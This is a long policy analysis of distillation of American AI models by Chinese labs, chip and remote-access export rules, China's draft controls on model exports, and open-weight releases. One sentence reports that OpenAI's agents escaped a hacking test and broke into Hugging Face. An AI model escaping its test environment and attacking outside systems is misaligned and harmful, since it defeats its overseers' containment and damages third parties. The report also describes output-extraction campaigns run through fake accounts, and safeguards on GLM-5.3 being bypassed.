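| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | 120–330 billion |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion |
| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million | 220–580 billion |

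The two Moonshot figures may include some of the same exchanges. Anthropic linked about 25,000 fake accounts to the Alibaba campaign, which ran from April to June. By September, Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based laboratories, according to ThePrint.

These quantities are large enough to matter, since Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. But CNAS overstates the case when it says that even a third of the February total exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens used in R1's imitation stage. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as much, and DeepSeek's actual share of that total was under 1 per cent. By Lambert's estimate, DeepSeek took less from Claude in the disclosed campaign than it had used to train R1. The evidence of large-scale copying is much stronger for MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba than for DeepSeek.

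Anthropic caught MiniMax using Claude while MiniMax was still training a model of its own. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the new model was more useful than its predecessor, which suggests that denying rivals the latest release would put them at some disadvantage.

The most serious allegation, made by the president's science adviser, Kratsios, is harder to assess. He accused Moonshot of using Fable's answers to improve Kimi K3. Because of the June order, Fable 5 was on sale for only about half of the five weeks between its release and Kimi K3's, so Moonshot could have used those answers only late in Kimi K3's training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) confirms that one distillation campaign involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

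Eight researchers from seven institutions outside the American companies found behaviour in Kimi and GLM models that was consistent with distillation, but one of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that there was "no proof".

Congressional committees have drawn stronger conclusions. In 2025 the House Select Committee on China found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. In November 2026 a joint report by that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee stated in Finding 3 that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". In the foreword, the chairmen cite federal investigations that found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Those investigations support the claim that Chinese developers copied from American models. Whether much of their progress rests on copying also depends on what they could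 have done without it, and evidence about accounts can't show that.

CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not invest in distillation unless it helped them. That is a good reason to think it helps, but distillation can be worth doing even if it saves only a few weeks, particularly when fake accounts cost much less than computing power. CNAS also points out that China has a weaker industry for supplying expert training data, which suggests that Chinese developers may get some of that data from American models instead.

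According to the second half of Finding 3, American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. A rival barred from Claude could still buy that data, so restricting access to hosted models would cut off only part of the American contribution.

### What Chinese developers do themselves

DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it accepted that the web pages in R1's training data contained some AI-generated text. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about distillation and delays in November.

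Chinese companies have also made advances that other developers could use. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with MLA, which reduces the working memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation and compares several answers to the same question. It estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 computing operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. The company says the model's new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters match models with two to three trillion.

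MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They would have less reason to experiment so much if they could copy a finished American model.

Rivals can also learn from American companies without querying their models, and a ban on hosted access would do little to stop this. Researchers change jobs, and the release of a new kind of model shows others that it is possible. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

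Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers can catch up through their own ideas or by reproducing published ones. American companies have more computing power for experiments, probably have the best researchers, and can borrow Chinese ideas too, especially from open-weight models. Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps the developer that is behind. Epoch AI considers it the most convincing explanation of how laboratories with little computing power could keep up.

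### No experiment gives the answer in months

No published experiment estimates how much of the lag distillation removes. According to CNAS, a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders lack the starting model, the company's own data, and a full set of the answers it collected. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

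Comparing finished models does not settle how much Chinese developers relied on copying American ones. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and worse at abstract puzzles, as one would expect if programming skills were easier to copy. But CNAS concedes that the same pattern would appear if developers cared more about useful skills.

The closest available evidence comes from estimates of how much computing power distillation saves. Ai2, an American research institute, trained its Olmo 3 model on about a sixth as many tokens as the best comparable open models. Distillation was only one of the techniques it used, so Epoch AI treats that reduction as an upper limit on what distillation saved in this case. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a laboratory needs severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten, and it calls this guess weak.

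### Chips and rented computing power

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. American chip controls are one cause of the gap. Chinese companies have responded by making their own chips, smuggling American ones and renting American chips in other countries.

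Chinese data centres also remain small by American standards. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites, not the countries' total computing capacity.

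Huawei's chips are already useful for running models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. That doesn't show that the chips can train a frontier model as well as Nvidia's can, but DeepSeek can train models on any Nvidia chips it no longer needs to serve customers.

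In November 2026 the American government moved against renting. BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
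- The limit applies to all such customers of a data centre together, and data centres that work as a single unit count as one.
- Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

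The rule also formally removed the Biden-era control on model weights.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them could repeat R1's training in about five months. A run of 10^26 operations, the old threshold for controlling weights, would take them more than ten years. A Chinese company could still rent several unconnected sites for experiments or serving customers, but it couldn't easily combine them to train a frontier model.

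Enforcement is less certain. The threat of future restrictions has little effect on a data centre operator that already has all the chips it wants, and Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers both strict enforcement and a trade deal that relaxes the controls, and says a middle path is more likely than either.

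### The delays of November 2026 and the nine-month forecast

The best evidence that either measure works is a Reuters report of 26 November, which relies on anonymous sources close to the companies. The Business Times published the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it cannot explain much of the earlier delay.

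A source at Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed the company's work. According to Constantin, Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. This is some of the clearest evidence that access matters to Chinese developers, and that they can switch to distilling other models.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it trains on rented computing power abroad. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that Nvidia chips overseas had been crucial to Kimi K3. Moonshot expects that losing all such access could lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more, with Kimi K4 arriving around mid-2027. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

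A longer interval between releases would also increase the average lag. If Moonshot were the only supplier and every model came out 64 days behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the average lag would be about five months with a release every 180 days and about eight months with one every 365 days. Other Chinese developers would probably reduce the lag somewhat by releasing models in between.

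Ahmed's forecast that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months is therefore plausible, but it comes from a news analysis and gives only a maximum. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A nine-month lag would be longer than average but within that range, and one slow release would not be enough to show that the controls had caused it.

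### Which measure would lengthen the lag more

A simple model helps to compare the two measures. Suppose that more chips and better methods together make the leading developers' training ten times as effective every year, and that rivals learn the methods at the same time. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then be a year behind. Distillation reduces the lag by making the rival's computing go further:

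lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(computing gap ÷ distillation saving)

The computing gap is the leader's computing power divided by the rival's. The saving is the factor by which distillation reduces the computing power the rival needs to get the same result. The numbers below are invented, though a saving of three is consistent with Epoch AI's guess.

| Case | Computing gap | Distillation saving | Lag in months |
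|---|---|---|---|
| No new restriction | 10 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Safeguards make distillation less useful | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Distillation stops | 10 | None | 12.0 |
| Rival loses half its computing | 20 | 3 | 9.9 |
| Rival loses three-quarters of its computing | 40 | 3 | 13.5 |

Distillation saves a rival 5.7 months in this case, so stopping it entirely can add at most that much to the rival's lag. Cuts in computing power have no such limit, but they must be large to cause a long delay, since halving a rival's computing power sets it back by only 3.6 months.

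Safeguards can work sooner, because a laboratory that loses access to the model it is distilling has less data for the model it is training now. Developers can watch for suspicious patterns of use, hide their models' reasoning and verify more accounts without waiting for a new law. But they probably can't stop distillation completely. CNAS notes that a laboratory can spread its questions over several companies' platforms, so that each company sees only part of the campaign, and that cloud companies promise customers not to share their prompts with model developers. Once one Chinese company has trained a skill into its model and published the weights, others can distil the skill from that model without contacting an American company.

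Restricting access by nationality would add little. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies when they collected millions of answers through false accounts. The June order probably interrupted the copying of Fable 5, but only because nobody could use the model. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so governments also lacked an obvious legal tool.

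Chip controls take longer to work because companies keep the chips they already have. The remote-access rule should work faster than a ban on shipments, since the owner of rented chips can end the lease, but it would mainly affect models released from mid-2027 onwards. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make more of its own chips.

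The two measures also reinforce each other. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and CNAS points out that distillation frees Chinese developers' chips for other work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) singles out distillation because it may have a large effect and looks easier to fix than other ways China benefits from American AI. That is a reasonable argument for acting on distillation first, but well-enforced limits on computing power should increase the lag more over several years.

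### Evidence to look for in 2027

Researchers could run a smaller version of the experiment that CNAS describes. They could take a Chinese open-weight model from before its final stages of training and finish training it twice with the same computing budget, using a large set of Claude's answers in only one run. Anthropic would have to permit this. Researchers could then compare the two versions on private tests and use the rate of progress at the frontier to convert the difference into months. The result would cover only the later stages of training, but the disclosed campaigns seem to have helped most in those stages.

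Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot may provide a rougher test, because both face the same safeguards against distillation but Moonshot depends more on rented chips abroad. If Moonshot's Kimi K4 is late and weak while Z.ai's GLM-5.5 stays close to the frontier, the remote-access rule is the more likely cause. If both fall behind by about the same amount, the safeguards are a better explanation, though Z.ai's sources expect the rule to affect Z.ai too. If both companies are still within about six months of the best American models at the end of 2027, despite strict enforcement and without new large-scale copying, they did not need the access as much as Finding 3 implies.

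## Whether strong open-weight models will keep being released

The argument that American restrictions are futile depends on someone continuing to publish strong weights. In 2026, most of the strongest open weights came from a few Chinese companies, which have to obey their government. These companies could keep building models close to the American frontier but stop releasing the weights. In October, the Chinese government proposed requiring export licences for the most capable models, though it promised to approve open releases automatically.

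### The summer talks

Chinese officials began talks with AI companies in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to their models, and Reuters reported the talks on 7 July. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, the officials considered licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. They also raised the idea of treating the theft or leak of Chinese model technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

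OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* cites two people involved in the talks as saying that China's Ministry of Commerce had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights and the transfer of important training data abroad. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service.

The ministry also wanted to stop Western companies from buying promising Chinese start-ups. Manus, which makes an AI agent, had moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The journalist 荣 (Rong, 2026) writes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the case pushed officials towards the controls they proposed in October.

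Publication continued during the talks. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* pointed out that officials had decided nothing, but still advised businesses that relied on Chinese open models to have a backup.

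### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

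One part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register a deal with the ministry before exporting any listed technology. This covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of its owner to a foreigner. Deals already under way must be registered too. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, for which the announcement sets no date.

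According to Rong, the draft would require a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Other entries would require a licence to export a model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and ban the export of any model trained on "core data". Under one of the separate tests for agents, an agent would need a licence if it could split a job into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them.

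The first test uses the same compute threshold as the Biden administration's control on weights, but the American rule applied only to closed models that also outperformed the best open-weight ones. China's draft would cover any model that meets even one test, so it could cover efficient developers' models that fall below the compute threshold. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a twenty-fifth of the compute in the first test, and its newer V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, fewer than the second test requires. But Rong says V4 Pro ranks in the world's top ten, so it would meet the third.

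The ranking test adjusts automatically as models improve, while the other two would cover more models every year unless officials raised the thresholds. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. It would also have to choose which ranking to use, since a model can be in the top ten on one and outside it on another.

The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 is over the parameter limit, but its weights are public, so the draft would not restrict them. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, would not qualify for the exclusion.

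### What each government counts as an export

In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson explained the draft to CCTV News (央视新闻). An export takes place when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a restricted model through an API, an app or a website receives only a service, which is not an export. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export, although a company that uses its own foreign cloud could get automatic approval.

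The American government took almost the opposite position in June, when it treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export.

| Activity | American position, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a hosted model | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not an export |
| A company installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed for the same two models | Licence needed if the model meets a test |
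| A company publishes new weights | No specific control after May 2025 | Automatic licence if the model meets a test |
| Someone downloads weights that are already public | Generally outside export law | Outside the draft |

Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to keep its data in its own building. Under the Chinese draft, the bank could freely download Kimi K3, but the developer of ERNIE 5.0 would need a licence to install its model there. The bank could use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet, but its data would then go to a Chinese company that could end the service.

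If Beijing restricted the release of new weights, people shut out of American models could still use Chinese ones as a service, but they would depend on the provider because they wouldn't have their own copy.

### Whether approval would stay automatic

The exclusion for public technology protects weights that are already published. An unpublished model is not in the public domain, so its first release would still be an export. The spokesperson promised automatic licences for those releases, which would let a company publish almost as soon as it had filed the paperwork.

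Later events support the promise. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. On 4 November, during the comment period, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, well over the proposed limit.

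But some influential Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a Supreme People's Court roundtable. Under it, companies would only have to file a notice before releasing basic models. Frontier models would have to pass a security assessment and face real export controls, and companies would normally not publish the most sensitive ones. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing any weights that people could use to find flaws in computer systems, which would rule out nearly every strong coding model.

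The draft leaves open whether a strong general model would be banned or need a licence. The spokesperson gave AI-driven generation of malicious code as an example of a banned technology, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws as one that would need a licence. Strong general models can do both. Officials probably mean specialised tools, because a broader reading would contradict their promise to encourage open release. If they applied the ban to a general model, automatic approval would not help, because a company cannot get a licence for a banned technology.

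Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. That seems right, because once companies are used to filing for permission, the ministry can tighten control by reviewing the filings more slowly. The registration system also suits private deals better than public releases, because the ministry asks who will receive the technology and in which country, and a company that posts weights online cannot know either.

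### Why China allows publication

Beijing has practical reasons to let companies publish their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing partly makes up for this, because developers around the world then improve Chinese models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. People have made more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone.

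Open models also win China influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to help developing countries use AI. One Chinese law professor expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Ending open releases would undermine that influence.

Chinese officials also value open weights because government offices, banks and the army can run a model offline on secret data. This is a weaker reason for releasing weights publicly, since developers could give those users private copies.

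An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little for China's security, because most people can't run the largest models at a dangerous scale and the United States, which can, has better models of its own. The point about the United States would no longer hold if a Chinese model became the best available, which is also when other countries would most want to download it.

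The companies have their own reasons to release open weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said its leaders changed their minds about openness after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Li added that a Chinese company had to be open to reach American customers because "people just don't accept your API".

Other companies earn more by keeping their models closed. ByteDance does not publish its Doubao models, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. According to Chinese press reports, Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about API income. Alibaba has since published a version of the larger Qwen3.8-Max, so commercial interests have not always prevented a release.

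### The GLM-5.3 delay

A Chinese developer may withhold weights without a government order, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The company announced the model on 14 August and offered it as a service, but withheld the weights for another two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. During that time, it gave selected security companies access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

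Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than the company intended. Z.ai wrote in the model's Hugging Face description that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". All of the improvement came from further training of the model underlying GLM-5.2, which was already public.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or altered GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

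Two weeks was too short to give most defenders much protection. Finding and repairing flaws takes about 44 days, based on the figures used earlier for Mythos Preview, and users then need time to install the fixes. The extra safety work also did not make the safeguards robust, since Anthropic's researchers later bypassed them in most of their tests.

The release also came with a new kind of licence. KIberblick reports that a company that offers AI models as a service and has group revenue above $10 billion a year must pass a security review, designed by Z.ai, before using GLM-5.3 commercially. The clause affects a handful of very large cloud companies and will not stop criminals from using the model, but it makes GLM-5.3 less open than GLM-5.2, which had no such condition. Z.ai kept the older, unrestricted terms for a smaller version called GLM-5.3 Flash.

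A developer worried about misuse could publish its second-best model and sell the best one as a service. Open-weight models would keep appearing, but further behind the frontier.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Z.ai could not recall GLM-5.3 even if Beijing ordered it to, because downloaded copies run without the company's involvement. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads in a month. Some were repeat downloads, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many copies to trace.

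Other developers also modify the copies. The full model takes up 1,508 gigabytes, and within a day or so of its release they had compressed it into versions as small as 217 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Hugging Face soon listed 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. These versions would remain if Z.ai or the Chinese government took down the original page.

A ban on new releases would therefore not immediately reduce the capabilities people can obtain, but its effect would grow as closed models improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published it. If it turned out to be the last strong open-weight release, it would be 429 days behind by November 2027.

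Even then, published models could still improve. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but more than doubled its score for exploiting software flaws, and another well-funded laboratory could do the same with weights it had already downloaded. This would be much harder for a hobbyist, because Z.ai needed a huge number of practice tasks and used AI agents to build some of them.

### American pressure on Chinese models

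By July, some people in Washington were proposing to ban open-weight models from certain countries or to require labels stating their country of origin, according to Cheung and Wang. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. The sanctions that Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened would go further than labels, because American companies might have to stop hosting a sanctioned developer's models.

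None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights. The weights could stay on Chinese websites, where users elsewhere could still download them. Labels would be hard to enforce, since anyone can rename a model.

But an American ban might reduce the supply of open models by making publication less rewarding. If Li is right that Zhipu publishes partly to win American customers, a ban would remove one of its reasons to do so. Beijing would still want influence in developing countries and business for its chipmakers, so a ban alone probably wouldn't end Chinese releases. But it could lead a company like Alibaba, which is already divided over openness, to stop publishing its models.

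If the American alternative that the joint House report recommends were open-weight, it would add another publisher and make the worldwide supply of open-weight models more secure.

### American and European alternatives

Two large Western models came out in the autumn of 2026. The French company Mistral published the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models at release, on the index that Raschka used.

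These releases put a rough limit on how much outsiders would lose if Chinese developers stopped publishing model weights. At first, outsiders would keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better than Ergo. It was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and falls another day behind every day, so it would be 175 days behind in late February 2027. From then on, a new American model that came as close to the frontier as Ergo did would be the better choice. On these figures, the best downloadable model would be roughly six months behind on release instead of two or three.

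That assumes Western companies keep publishing, and the developers of the strongest closed models show little sign of releasing their weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with such models, but it also had first-hand evidence of the danger, because its agents had escaped a hacking test a few weeks earlier and broken into Hugging Face.

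Amazon is in a different position because it can make money from a free model by renting customers the servers to run it on. It is also an American company, so US officials could ask it to hold back a future model, as they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But the supply of strong open-weight models would end only if the American, Chinese and French governments all acted, or if the companies stopped releasing them for their own reasons.

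### What to watch

The final catalogue will show whether open releases still get automatic approval, which ranking officials will use, and whether the entries on hacking tools cover general models. If it requires a security assessment for frontier models instead of approving them automatically, Chen's stricter scheme will have become policy.

Gradient Flow expected the earliest real signal to come from how Chinese companies released their next models. The time between a model's launch and the publication of its weights is easy to check:

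| Model | Launched as a service | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |

Announcement No. 48 came between the second and third releases and made no visible difference to the wait. The next good test is Z.ai's GLM-5.5. At about 3 trillion parameters, it would be well over the proposed limit, whereas GLM-5.3 had 753 billion. Chip shortages may delay its launch, so the wait should be counted from the actual launch date rather than the planned one.

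If the weights of GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 are both released within about two weeks of launch, automatic approval is probably working. If one company publishes promptly and the other keeps its best model closed, the more likely explanation is a business or safety decision. Long delays at both companies, especially if they still released smaller models on time, would suggest that Beijing had started holding back the strongest weights.

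## Who lost and who gained access in practice

The June order cut off Anthropic's customers from Fable 5 for 18 days, wherever they lived, but few of them seem to have left the company over it. Users moved a great deal of work to Chinese open-weight models in 2026, but they were already doing so in the spring, before the order, mainly because the models were cheap. The best usage data cover American businesses, so the effect on foreign customers, whom the order targeted, is the hardest to measure.

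### American customers

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 four days after it went on sale. Vercel, an American company, runs AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from customers' software to many developers' models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that these customers sent 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 they sent to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Most customers had barely begun to use Fable 5 when they lost it, and Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout.

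Spending data from Ramp, a payment-card company, show no mass departure from Anthropic among its American business customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 42.4 per cent of them paid Anthropic in June, up 1.4 points from May. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), puts the figure for October at 44.8 per cent.

Those figures count customers, so they would still include a firm that moved half its work from Anthropic to another provider. Vercel also measures spending on its gateway, where Anthropic's share fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3 to 16.1 per cent. OpenAI may have picked up some work that Fable 5 would have done, but Anthropic's share was about as low in April, before Fable 5 was available.

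Fable 5 sold poorly after it returned. In its first month it accounted for 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of the money they spent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp blames the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The order may have contributed indirectly. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study on a personal website, says Fable 5 returned with a weekly usage cap and automatically passed coding and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8. If so, customers in July were offered a more limited product than the one Anthropic had launched.

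### Foreign staff

Anthropic disabled the models "for all our customers", in the words of a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Its American employees could lawfully have kept using them, while their foreign colleagues had to wait two weeks for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

It is unknown how much research this delayed. Anthropic shut out every customer, so American staff at companies that used the models, such as Legion, lost access along with their foreign colleagues.

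### Foreign firms

Foreign and American firms lost access to Fable 5 for the same 18 days. But American firms could expect the government to restore their access eventually, while foreign firms had learned that Washington might single them out again. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quotes several British executives who now consider dependence on one American model an operational risk. Their comments show concern, but not how many firms changed supplier.

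The terms on which foreigners regained access to Fable 5 are also disputed. SC Media UK says the model returned with a system for verifying nationality, but no such system is mentioned in any of the published commitments.

Thomson Reuters, which is based in Toronto, moved some work away from Anthropic that summer. In August it announced its own model, adapted from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, for document reviews it had previously run on Claude (Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Its technology chief attributed the choice to cost and the benefits of specialising a smaller model, reasons that would have applied equally without the June order.

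### How much of the move to Chinese models the order caused

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models, provides the closest view of the 18 days. The table uses weekly token shares from *Quantitative Analysis*. The fourth column is the combined share of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week in June | Anthropic | Z.ai | Five Chinese developers | OpenAI |
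|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 (shutdown on the 12th) | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai's GLM models took most of what Anthropic lost. The table doesn't support this well. The five Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly, so Z.ai could have taken most of its new business from other Chinese companies. Z.ai's starting share was also not zero, since the same website counts about 63 billion tokens a day for the older GLM-5.1, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the total.

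The daily figures suggest that the release of GLM-5.2 also contributed to the increase in GLM traffic. Traffic was below its usual level on the three days after the shutdown, then jumped from 50 billion tokens on 15 June to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai made the model available to developers. A strong new model at a low price would probably have attracted them anyway, though the shutdown may have made more of them willing to try it.

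Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but only by 1.5 points from the week before Fable 5 was released. Its traffic fell by about 5 per cent from the peak, to 5.63 trillion tokens a week, still well above the roughly 4.6 trillion of early June. If the order caused the whole fall in share, it moved about 3 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, a small part of the growth in Chinese models' use over the year.

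Most of that growth began earlier. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) reports that by early November, Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter for 28 weeks in a row. Their lead therefore dates from late April. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter rose from under 10 per cent to about 60 per cent in the year to July.

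On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 per cent in April to 29 per cent in June. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a share of 28.4 per cent on 24 June, when Fable 5 was still switched off, and 62 per cent on 22 August. More than half the increase therefore came after the order ended. Fear of another shutdown could have contributed, but so could the release of Kimi K3 in July.

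Companies that switched models usually gave price as the reason. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default in June. 凤凰网 reports that Lindy's monthly AI bill had exceeded its payroll, and that the change cut the cost of running models by about 95 per cent. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending.

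The joint House report reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that this use is hard to track (Finding 1). It attributes the adoption to cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and says the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance (Finding 2) (House Homeland Security Committee). Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had already adopted Chinese models when the committees opened their inquiry in April with letters to both companies, so the order can't explain their choice. This fits Williams's warning about a cheaper, open alternative.

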